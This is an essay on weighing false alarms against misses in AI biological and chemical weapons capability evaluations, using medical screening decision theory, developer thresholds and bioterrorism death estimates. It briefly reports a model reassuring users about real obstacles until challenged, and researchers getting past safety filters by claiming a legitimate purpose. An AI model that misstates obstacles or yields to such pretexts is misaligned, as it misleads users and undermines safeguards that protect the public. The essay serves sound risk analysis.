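# Weighing false alarms against misses when AI models are tested for biological and chemical weapons capability

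## The decision an evaluator makes and the two ways it can be wrong

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. These tests are called capability evaluations. Current models can explain a research paper, plan an experiment and suggest why the last one failed. This is useful to a vaccine researcher and, in principle, to someone trying to make a weapon. Evaluators, who may work for the developer or for an outside group, try to find out how much the model would help such a person. The developer then uses their answer to decide what protections the model needs and who may use it.

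Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other tools available to them, such as a search engine. A model that accurately recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Developers set a capability threshold in advance, the level at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed, and the evaluator judges whether the model has crossed it. A false alarm is a judgment that the model has crossed the threshold when it has not, and it burdens researchers with unnecessary restrictions. A miss is the opposite error, and it leads to a dangerous tool being released to the public without the safeguards meant for it.

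### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, gives their wording. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background.

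A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team that uses the model to get from design through deployment, work that "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". CB-1, by contrast, concerns how many people could do something already known to be possible. Anthropic revised the wording of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, so judgments from before and after that date are hard to compare directly.

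OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, sets two levels of its own for this field, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, which is close to CB-1. Critical covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which resembles CB-2, but it also covers a model that could complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no human involved. OpenAI measures a novice's uplift against the tools available in 2021, so later improvements in publicly available chatbots do not reduce the uplift it attributes to a new model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so all of this may have changed.

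Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, is a single "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition does not distinguish known weapons from novel ones, so a model could in principle reach the level by helping with either.

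### One model, from scores to release

Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 in the summer of 2026 shows how a developer gets from test scores to a release. For much of the testing, the company used an earlier snapshot of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal counts as a failure even when the model could have done the task.

Three automated tests were relevant to CB-1. On two long virology planning tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The third test concerned how DNA-synthesis companies screen orders. The model met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, but even the "low concern" mark requires all ten. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score would mean a design works biologically,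 and it plans to retire the test.

For CB-2, the company used harder, more open-ended tasks. In one, the model had to infer from a small dataset what makes unfamiliar RNA sequences score well, then design better ones. It scored above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field. In another, it predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and it outperformed a specialized protein model applied in the simplest way.

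Experts then worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

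Anthropic judges these results without a formula. On CB-1, it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes, and treated the model as though it does. On CB-2, it decided that the model does not pass, even though the model had passed at least the lower marks on both automated tests. This decision rested mostly on the human exercises, in which the model rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new, reassured users about real obstacles until challenged, and made mistakes that only a person with expertise would catch. Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary for the decision but not sufficient.

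That leaves a good deal to judgment, and outsiders have raised concerns. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to run its human exercises on a larger scale. When the successor model came out in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. His complaint is fair, because an outsider has little way to tell a careful clearance from a lenient one if nobody has said in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold.

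The CB-1 judgment led to five protections: classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, controls on who may have an exemption, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, rapid repair of those weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has the full set of filters. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organizations.

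### The four outcomes

For any one threshold, the model either has the capability or lacks it, and the evaluator can judge either way, so there are four possible cases.

| | The model has crossed the threshold | The model has not crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator judges that it has** | Correct alarm: safeguards go on, and they are needed | False alarm: safeguards go on, and users bear the cost for nothing |
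| **Evaluator judges that it has not** | Miss: the model goes out without the safeguards it needs | Correct clearance: the model goes out freely, and rightly |

Mythos 5.1 appears in the table twice, once per threshold. Its CB-1 judgment is either a correct alarm or a false alarm, and its CB-2 judgment is either a correct clearance or a miss. Nobody knows which at the time of the decision, and they may not find out afterwards, since we would expect years without an attack both from a harmless model and from a dangerous one that nobody happened to misuse.

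Most errors in estimating a model's capability don't change the evaluator's decision, because they don't move the estimate across the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 3 on the 0-to-4 uplift scale. An evaluator who rates a model at 2.2 when its true level is 1.2 still clears it correctly, but one who rates a model at 3.1 when its true level is 2.9 raises a false alarm, even though the error is smaller. Likewise, rating a true 3.9 as 3.2 still leads to a correct alarm, while rating a true 3.1 as 2.9 leads to a miss. A known bias in a test therefore matters a great deal for a model near the threshold and very little for one far from it.

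In practice, developers sometimes add safeguards even when they judge a model to be below a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and gave the public version extra biology filters anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, takes this as evidence that many real decisions fall in a grey area before any threshold is clearly crossed, and proposes warning levels in between. A middle response like this makes each error less harmful, because a miss still leaves some protection in place. However, it also adds more thresholds that a small measurement error could push a result across.

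Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, notes that determining precisely whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the relevant protections are in place. That is reasonable as far as safety goes, but a developer then has less reason to find out whether its alarm was false, even though users affected by the filters still have an interest in the answer.

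### Errors about models and errors about requests

People in this field use "false positive" for two different mistakes, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. An evaluator's false alarm is a mistake about a model. It happens once, at a decision about release, and affects everyone who uses the model. A safety classifier, the smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it flags, makes mistakes about single requests. Blocking a student's question about how a vaccine works, for example, is overblocking. This may happen thousands of times a day, but it isn't evidence that the evaluators misjudged the model. When Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 has fewer "false positives" than its predecessor had at launch, it means wrongly flagged requests.

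Whether the filters operate at all depends on the evaluators' judgment. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its High level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold in Capabilities Reports and covers the protections in separate Safeguards Reports. Anthropic's equivalent set of protections is the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) deployment standard, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that working to meet this standard pushed the company to build more accurate safeguards.

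Once the filters are on, they also make errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Claude Fable 5 as launched with almost all biology queries deliberately blocked. In the ordinary app, a flagged request goes to a weaker Claude model, and the user is told so. In the developer interface, flagged requests are refused by default.

Whether blocking a student's harmless question is justified depends on whether the evaluator judged the model correctly. If the alarm was correct, some blocked questions are a side effect of protecting the public, and better classifiers can reduce their number. If the alarm was false, the filters block questions without any benefit, and no improvement in the classifiers can justify them. If the evaluator missed a dangerous capability, there are no filters, so students have nothing to complain about, but nothing stops the rare dangerous request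 either. User complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether evaluators have set the right threshold.

### What a positive result is worth

Four quantities from medicine describe how far to trust a test. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that the test flags. Specificity is the share of non-hazardous models that it clears, so a specificity of 90% means a false-positive rate of 10%. The base rate is the probability, before the test, that the model is hazardous. Predictive value, which is what the evaluator wants to know, is the probability that a flagged model is hazardous (positive predictive value) or that a cleared one is not (negative predictive value).

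Imagine 1,000 models of which 10 are hazardous, a base rate of 1%, and a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The test flags 8 of the 10 hazardous models and misses 2. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. That makes 107 flagged models, of which 8 are hazardous:

8 / (8 + 99) ≈ 7.5%

Even when a fairly good test flags a model as hazardous, the model is about twelve times more likely to be harmless. The result is still informative, since it raises the probability of hazard from 1% to 7.5%, but that probability remains small because it started so low. A clearance is highly reliable here, since only 2 of the 893 models the test clears are hazardous.

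If half of the 1,000 models are hazardous, the same test flags 400 of those 500 and 50 of the other 500, so a flagged model has about an 89% chance of being hazardous. The greater concern is now the 550 models that pass, because 100 of them, or 18%, are hazardous.

The model being tested determines which of these cases is closer to a real evaluation. For a small model well behind the leaders, 1% may be about right or even too high. For a new model that outperforms several predecessors already treated as having CB-1 capabilities, the base rate is much higher even before testing. Anthropic reasoned this way about Opus 5, which it treats as having those capabilities because it is broadly more capable than such models. The base rate here is a degree of belief about one model, since there is no population of a thousand comparable models to count. Two evaluators can therefore get the same score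 on the same test and reasonably disagree about what it means.

The same arithmetic gives a worse result for requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. For every dangerous request it stops, it blocks about a thousand harmless ones, so nearly all of its blocks are mistakes even though it classifies 99% of requests correctly.

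## How medical screening weighs false alarms against misses

A test whose alarms are mostly wrong can still be worth acting on if ignoring a true case does far more harm than responding to a false one. Doctors face this problem whenever they screen people who feel well. They have had a formula for weighing the two errors since the 1970s, along with decades of results from screening programmes that produced both kinds of error in large numbers of people.

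### When to act on a probability

Take a patient who may have a disease and a doctor who must decide whether to treat. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated, and let C be the cost of treating someone who doesn't have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings the benefit with probability p and the cost with probability 1 − p. On average the patient gains

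p × B − (1 − p) × C

and the doctor should treat when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, or

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this way of deciding in the 1970s. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive the threshold from the values of the four possible outcomes and write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient.

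The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The ratio can also be worked out from a threshold. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives the example of a guideline team that would treat heart-attack patients more aggressively once their risk of dying within 30 days passes 2%. The team is implicitly valuing the benefit of one correct treatment at 49 times the harm of an unnecessary one.

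B also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, the same as the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A treatment that barely works has a high threshold however terrible the disease is, and so does a safeguard that barely hinders anyone.

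Often the doctor can also run a test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds. Below the lower one, even a positive result would not justify treatment, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, even a negative result would leave too much risk, so the doctor should treat without testing. A book from the National Academies Press describes an exercise test that would leave a patient with a 98% probability of disease after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who treats at anything over 50% would treat this patient either way and so has no reason to run the test.

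### Scoring a test by its consequences

Sensitivity and specificity do not show whether a test is worth using, since neither reflects how bad the errors are. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a score that does, called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and N the number of people tested. Here p now stands for the threshold probability. The last term, p/(1 − p), equals C/B and converts false alarms into units of true cases. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs when buying in euros and selling in dollars.

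Suppose that 1,000 patients take a test and 100 of them are ill. The test finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 200 of the 900 healthy ones. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms weigh as much as one true case, so the test scores

80/1,000 − 200/1,000 × 1/9 ≈ 0.058

This score is equivalent to finding 58 ill patients per 1,000 without treating anyone healthy. Treating all 1,000 without a test scores 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/9 = 0, the same as treating nobody. A doctor with this threshold should therefore use the test.

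Now suppose the disease is deadlier or the treatment gentler, so the threshold falls to 2%. The test scores 0.076, but treating everyone scores 0.082. The test is as accurate as before and still spares 700 healthy people an unnecessary treatment. But one missed case now counts as much as 49 unnecessary treatments, so sparing those 700 people makes up for only about 14 missed cases, and the test misses 20.

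| Threshold probability | False alarms that weigh as much as one true case | Net benefit of relying on the test | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.030 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.006 | −0.286 |

Treating nobody always scores zero. A decision curve plots these scores against the threshold, and Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives a way to find where the lines cross. A test beats treating everyone only if the rate of illness among the people it clears is below the threshold, and it beats treating nobody only if the rate among the people it flags is above the threshold. Here the test clears 720 people, of whom 20 are ill (2.8%), and flags 280, of whom 80 are ill (28.6%). The test is the best of the three options for any threshold between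 2.8% and 28.6%, so a doctor who knows their threshold is in that range does not need its exact value.

When people fear a miss enough and the hazard is common enough, acting on everyone beats relying on the test. Anthropic made much the same choice when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities because it could not confidently rule them out. Relying on the test becomes the better choice if the test improves or the disease is rarer. At the 2% threshold, a test that still flagged 200 healthy people would have to miss no more than 14 of the 100 ill people. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the original test would leave 2 ill people among the 772 it cleared, or 0.26%, and would beat treating everyone even at the 2% threshold.

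### Choosing the cut-off

Many tests produce a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as positive. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the share of ill people caught on the vertical axis and the share of healthy people flagged on the horizontal. As the cut-off falls, the curve for a useful test climbs steeply at first, because the people added are mostly ill, and then flattens out.

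Lowering the cut-off slightly catches a further share s of the ill and flags a further share f of the healthy. This gains base rate × s × B and costs (1 − base rate) × f × C. The best operating point is where the two are equal, which happens when the slope of the curve, s/f, is

(C/B) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

*Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses this rule to choose cut-offs for a liver-stiffness scan. If 10% of patients are ill and the threshold probability is 10%, the slope of the curve at the cut-off should be 1. If the threshold is 2% instead, the slope should be about 0.18, which is far along the flat part of the curve. The doctor should then keep lowering the cut-off until only one in fifty of the newly flagged patients is ill.

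Researchers often skip this step and maximize Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index weights misses and false alarms differently depending on the base rate, although it looks neutral. If a quarter of the patients are ill, one miss counts as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters are ill, the ratio is reversed. As Smits points out, an oncologist would hardly judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because more men have the disease. An evaluator who picks the cut-off with the highest overall accuracy also weights the errors, probably without meaning to, by counting one miss as equal to one false alarm.

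### What screening programmes learned

The formulas need values for B and C, which medicine has had to learn from experience. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), published by the World Health Organization, lists ten criteria for deciding whether to screen at all. The disease should be an important health problem with an accepted treatment, available facilities and a recognizable early stage. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the public. Doctors should understand how the disease develops and agree on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable relative to other medical spending, and the search for cases should be continuous. Only two of the ten criteria concern the test itself. Most of the others concern the disease and what happens after a positive result, and prostate screening shows why they are included.

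Prostate cancer screening starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that rises with cancer but also with harmless enlargement of the prostate. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026), 72% of people with a raised PSA level have no cancer. Up to 15% of men with prostate cancer get a normal result.

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer tested whether PSA screening saves lives. Starting in 1993, researchers in eight countries randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 either to be invited for repeated PSA tests or to receive no invitation. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a median of 23 years, the screening group had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer. According to NEJM Clinician, 1.4% of the men in that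 group died of it, compared with 1.6% of the others. That is one death prevented for every 456 men invited (95% confidence interval 306 to 943).

The harms were more common. According to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, 28% of the screened men had at least one positive result, and only 24% of the biopsies found cancer. Screening also led to 27 extra cancer diagnoses per 1,000 men, or about twelve for each death prevented. Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, written by a sceptical physician, gives that figure and adds that overall mortality was the same in both groups. The mortality comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half the men in each group died of other causes, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to detect among so many deaths.

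The assessment of screening also depended on how long the men had been followed. After nine years, screening had prevented 7 deaths per 10,000 men, and after 23 years it had prevented 22. Between the 16-year and 23-year reports, the number of men invited per death prevented fell from 628 to 456. An early audit made the programme look worse than it was, because most of the benefit came well after the biopsies and surgery.

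Experts still disagree about prostate cancer screening despite this evidence. The UK committee's model predicts that at age 60 half of the cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. Treating them can have severe side effects. Six months after prostate surgery, 66% of men have moderate or severe erectile dysfunction and 19% have moderate to severe incontinence. In May 2026 the committee recommended screening only for men with both a BRCA2 gene variant and a family history of cancer, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026). A month earlier, NCCN, an alliance of American cancer centres, had taken the opposite view in *The Benefits of Prostate Cancer Screening Outweigh the Harms* (2026). In November the American Cancer Society also recommended regular PSA testing, according to Shroff's *American Cancer Society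 Updates Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines, Recommending Regular PSA Testing* (2026).

The American alliance argues that doctors now rely much less on invasive tests, which makes a false alarm less harmful. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the UK model already included an MRI scan before any biopsy. Part of the disagreement must be about how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each life saved, which a longer trial would not settle.

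Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. This differs from a false alarm because the patient does have the disease, but would have died of something else first. In breast screening by mammography, estimates of overdiagnosis range from 0 to 54% of detected cancers. *Mammographic screening*, a 2025 review, gives 11 to 22% for the randomized trials and about one in seven for women aged 50 to 74 screened every two years. *Economic evaluation of breast MRI in screening* puts the most plausible range at 1 to 10%, after adjusting for women's underlying risk and for how much earlier screening leads to a diagnosis.

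The estimates vary this much because nobody can observe overdiagnosis directly. Doctors generally treat the cancers they find, and *ESR Essentials* explains in its guidance on breast screening that there is no way to tell which patients didn't need the treatment. Researchers therefore have to compare the number of cancers found with the number they would have expected without screening. The accuracy of a Norwegian study, *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, depends on its assumption that cancers which were not overdiagnosed stayed as common as they had been between 1980 and 1985, before screening began.

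AI evaluation can also produce overdiagnosis. A test may correctly find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though nobody would ever have used the model for an attack. The safeguards then have all their downsides but prevent nothing. A better capability test would not reveal this, because whether anyone attempts an attack depends on people rather than the model.

False alarms are easier to accept when they are easy to correct, as in newborn screening. A laboratory checks a few drops of blood from a baby's heel for rare conditions. One is phenylketonuria, which affects roughly one baby in 10,000 and damages the brain unless the child starts a special diet early. If the test caught every case and flagged one healthy baby in 1,000, it would produce ten false alarms for every true case, a much worse ratio than the PSA test's. But a positive result usually leads to a second test,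 so a false alarm typically means another blood sample and some anxious days for the family. An evaluator of AI models who can follow a cheap first test with a more accurate one also has some freedom to accept false alarms from the first.

### Where the analogy breaks down

AI evaluators can use medicine's threshold formula, but with less confidence in the numbers that go into it. Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula for a single decision, so it still applies when evaluators judge only a handful of models a year. A doctor treating one patient relies on results from thousands of others because, as Djulbegovic and colleagues note, nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm a particular person. Evaluators have no such record of similar cases to check their probability estimates against.

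Doctors and researchers can also eventually find out whether their tests were right. A biopsy follows the PSA test, and the European researchers could count deaths in two randomly chosen groups. Capability evaluations have no equivalent check, so evaluators cannot directly measure the sensitivity or specificity of their tests, or calculate the rates among flagged and cleared models that Hoessly's comparison requires. They can retest an old model with better methods to see whether they underestimated it, which would be well worth doing more often. Retesting would correct some errors about capability, but evaluators would still learn little about how much harm a miss had caused.

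People who want a weapon can respond to screening policy, whereas a tumour cannot. They can look for ways around one model's safeguards or switch to another model that evaluators have cleared. The benefit of protecting a model therefore depends on what else is available, and a safeguard that worked in testing may fail once people have studied it. Unlike a missed cancer, which affects one patient, a missed dangerous capability is available to everyone with access to the model.

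Errors in AI evaluation are also likely to be correlated. If a blood test misses one man's cancer, that has little bearing on the next man's result. But AI developers use similar tests and sometimes the same outside evaluators. Suppose ten developers each test a similar hazardous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the hazard. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same flawed test, the chance could be as high as 20%. Agreement between developers is therefore weak evidence unless their methods differ.

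In medicine, the same person bears the harm from both a false alarm and a miss, so Vickers and colleagues let the threshold vary with the patient's preferences. A patient with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. With an AI model, no single party can weigh both errors on its own behalf as a patient can, because researchers and other users bear most of the harm from a false alarm and the general public bears the harm from a miss. The developer usually sets the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

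Finally, p must be defined carefully so that the formula doesn't count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the formula goes wrong for patients who have already had one blood clot, because a second clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so doctors count it twice. An evaluator could make the same mistake by defining a hazardous model as one that will contribute to an attack, which already includes the chance of an attack in p, and then reducing B because attacks are unlikely.

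### When nobody knows the probabilities

Some critics reject the calculation altogether when the probabilities are unknown. Many writers follow the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A doctor can base a 5% estimate of a patient's cancer risk on similar patients, but an evaluator who gives a new model a 5% chance of being hazardous may only be guessing. If the threshold is also near 5%, a small change in that guess reverses the decision, and the calculation makes the guess look more precise than it is.

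One alternative is the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version requires anyone who wants to release something to show first that it is safe. The principle is appealing when the risk is a biological or chemical weapon, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo an attack.

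The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has replied that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids too much, because restrictions carry risks too. A filter that slows vaccine research might lead to deaths, and prostate surgery done "to be safe" has left men incontinent when their cancers would never have hurt them. The Rio version avoids this problem by requiring measures to be cost-effective, but someone still has to compare costs and benefits.

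In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed another alternative, which is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between how a choice turns out and how the best choice would have turned out. Acting on a harmless case leads to a regret of C, and failing to act on a hazardous one leads to a regret of B. If the only options are to act or not to act, the minimax-regret rule is to act whenever B is greater than C, whatever the probability of a hazard. If the response can vary in strength, the rule favours a partial one. For example, if B is nine times C, and both the protection and the burden rise in proportion to the strength of the safeguards, then safeguards at 90% strength limit the regret to 0.9C in either case.

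For the 1,000 patients, the minimax-regret rule favours treating everyone once a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The test misses 20% of ill people, so if B is nine times C, its largest average regret is 0.2 × 9C, or 1.8C, while treating everyone has a largest regret of only C. Net benefit favours the test until a miss is 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The two rules differ because minimax regret does not use the fact that 900 of the 1,000 patients are healthy. Leaving out that information would be a serious mistake in a hospital, but there may be no such information for a new AI model, which is the strongest argument for using the rule there.

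The minimax regret rule has other weaknesses. The statistician Herman Chernoff showed in 1954 that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects. The rule is also very sensitive to the worst case on the list, so someone can reverse the decision by imagining a worse catastrophe, without any evidence that it might happen. Djulbegovic and colleagues mention that researchers have built versions of the threshold model around regret, partly because doctors' real decisions depart from the original model. These versions may describe doctors' decisions better, but that does not show that the doctors are deciding well.

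Defenders of expected costs also reply, more generally, that nobody can avoid choosing a threshold. Vickers and colleagues point out that a doctor who learns that a patient's risk is 40% cannot use the result without being able to say whether that is high or low. A developer that releases or restricts a model has likewise acted as if the probability of hazard were below or above some level, and it is better to state that level so that others can dispute it. The calculation does not need exact inputs. Smits argues that it can be enough to know which of the two errors is more important to avoid, and a decision curve shows whether one option is better across a range of thresholds. But the range itself has to be justified, and Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold has no connection to real harms and benefits.

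I think this reply succeeds in many cases but not all.

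## Estimating what a miss costs

In the threshold formula, B is the benefit of acting on a true case. For a hazardous AI model, B is the harm that safeguards would prevent, and an evaluator who misses the hazard gives up that benefit. This harm can't be estimated from past cases because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, with or without AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research group GovAI, instead combines estimates of separate factors. It considers only a scenario in which one to five attackers engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

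### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti multiplies six quantities. The first three give the number of people who could engineer a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. Multiplying that number by the next two gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying by the last gives the expected deaths per year.

| Quantity | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with relevant education and enough money | Statistics on degrees and household wealth | High |
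| Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Surveys and interviews with experts, who disagree | Low |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, without getting caught | Records of past terrorist plots | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Comparison with other rare kinds of violence | Low |
| Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | Low |
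| Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics since 1600 | High |

The ratings in the last column are Righetti's own. Some of the experts interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle with laboratory work outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. The share who would try is even harder to estimate. Righetti compares it with the rate of attempts to assassinate US presidents, among other things, and warns that public databases leave out many plots that failed early.

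The next step is to ask what would change if AI crossed two thresholds, which Righetti calls "AI Lab Coach" and "AI Ops Coach". AI crosses the first if a randomized trial finds that it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesize an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. It crosses the second if it helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates satisfactory. The results below assume no further safeguards, and 90% intervals are in brackets.

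| | Before | After crossing both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, median of eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, median of eleven reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

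The increase of 12,000 deaths a year comes to about $100 billion, using the US government's figure of roughly $8.75 million per statistical life. This calculation can't directly use the scores that developers usually publish. A score of 0.81 on a virology planning task, like one that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, does not measure how many more graduates would succeed in a laboratory.

Even with a trial result, these estimates would need further assumptions. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of biology PhDs, and that twice as many people without PhDs would try once success becomes easier. Without the second assumption, the same inputs give a yearly chance of about 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives, which no capability test can check.

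The headline figures are medians from a simulation, so they may also be too low for an expected-cost calculation, which uses averages. When a few outcomes are far worse than the rest, the average is well above the median. If the simulated deaths follow a log-normal distribution, the reported interval implies an average about four times the median, so the increase would be about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000.

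The eleven reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their estimates, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. Taken separately, the six experts expected AI to have a smaller effect. Their median estimate rose from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, an increase a sixth as large as Righetti's.

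A survey of 272 AI experts provides a very rough check on Righetti's figures, which imply about a 5% chance of an epidemic over five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years, even with practical mitigations in place. The two numbers are hardly comparable, because the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone.

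### From a yearly figure to the cost of one miss

Righetti's 12,000 deaths are the yearly harm once AI has these capabilities and nobody adds safeguards. An evaluator who misses one hazardous model is responsible for only part of that:

cost of a miss = added deaths per year × share that safeguards would avert × years until the miss stops mattering

Safeguards would probably avert a smaller share of the harm than tests of them suggest. A filter might stop 99% of dangerous requests in testing and still prevent much less than 99% of the harm, because the most persistent attackers are the most likely to succeed. In the survey data that Righetti used, about 85% of the successes among science graduates came from people willing to work at it for at least six months. Someone that patient would also spend time looking for a way around a filter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,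 Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such safeguards as improving but imperfect, and mentions researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose.

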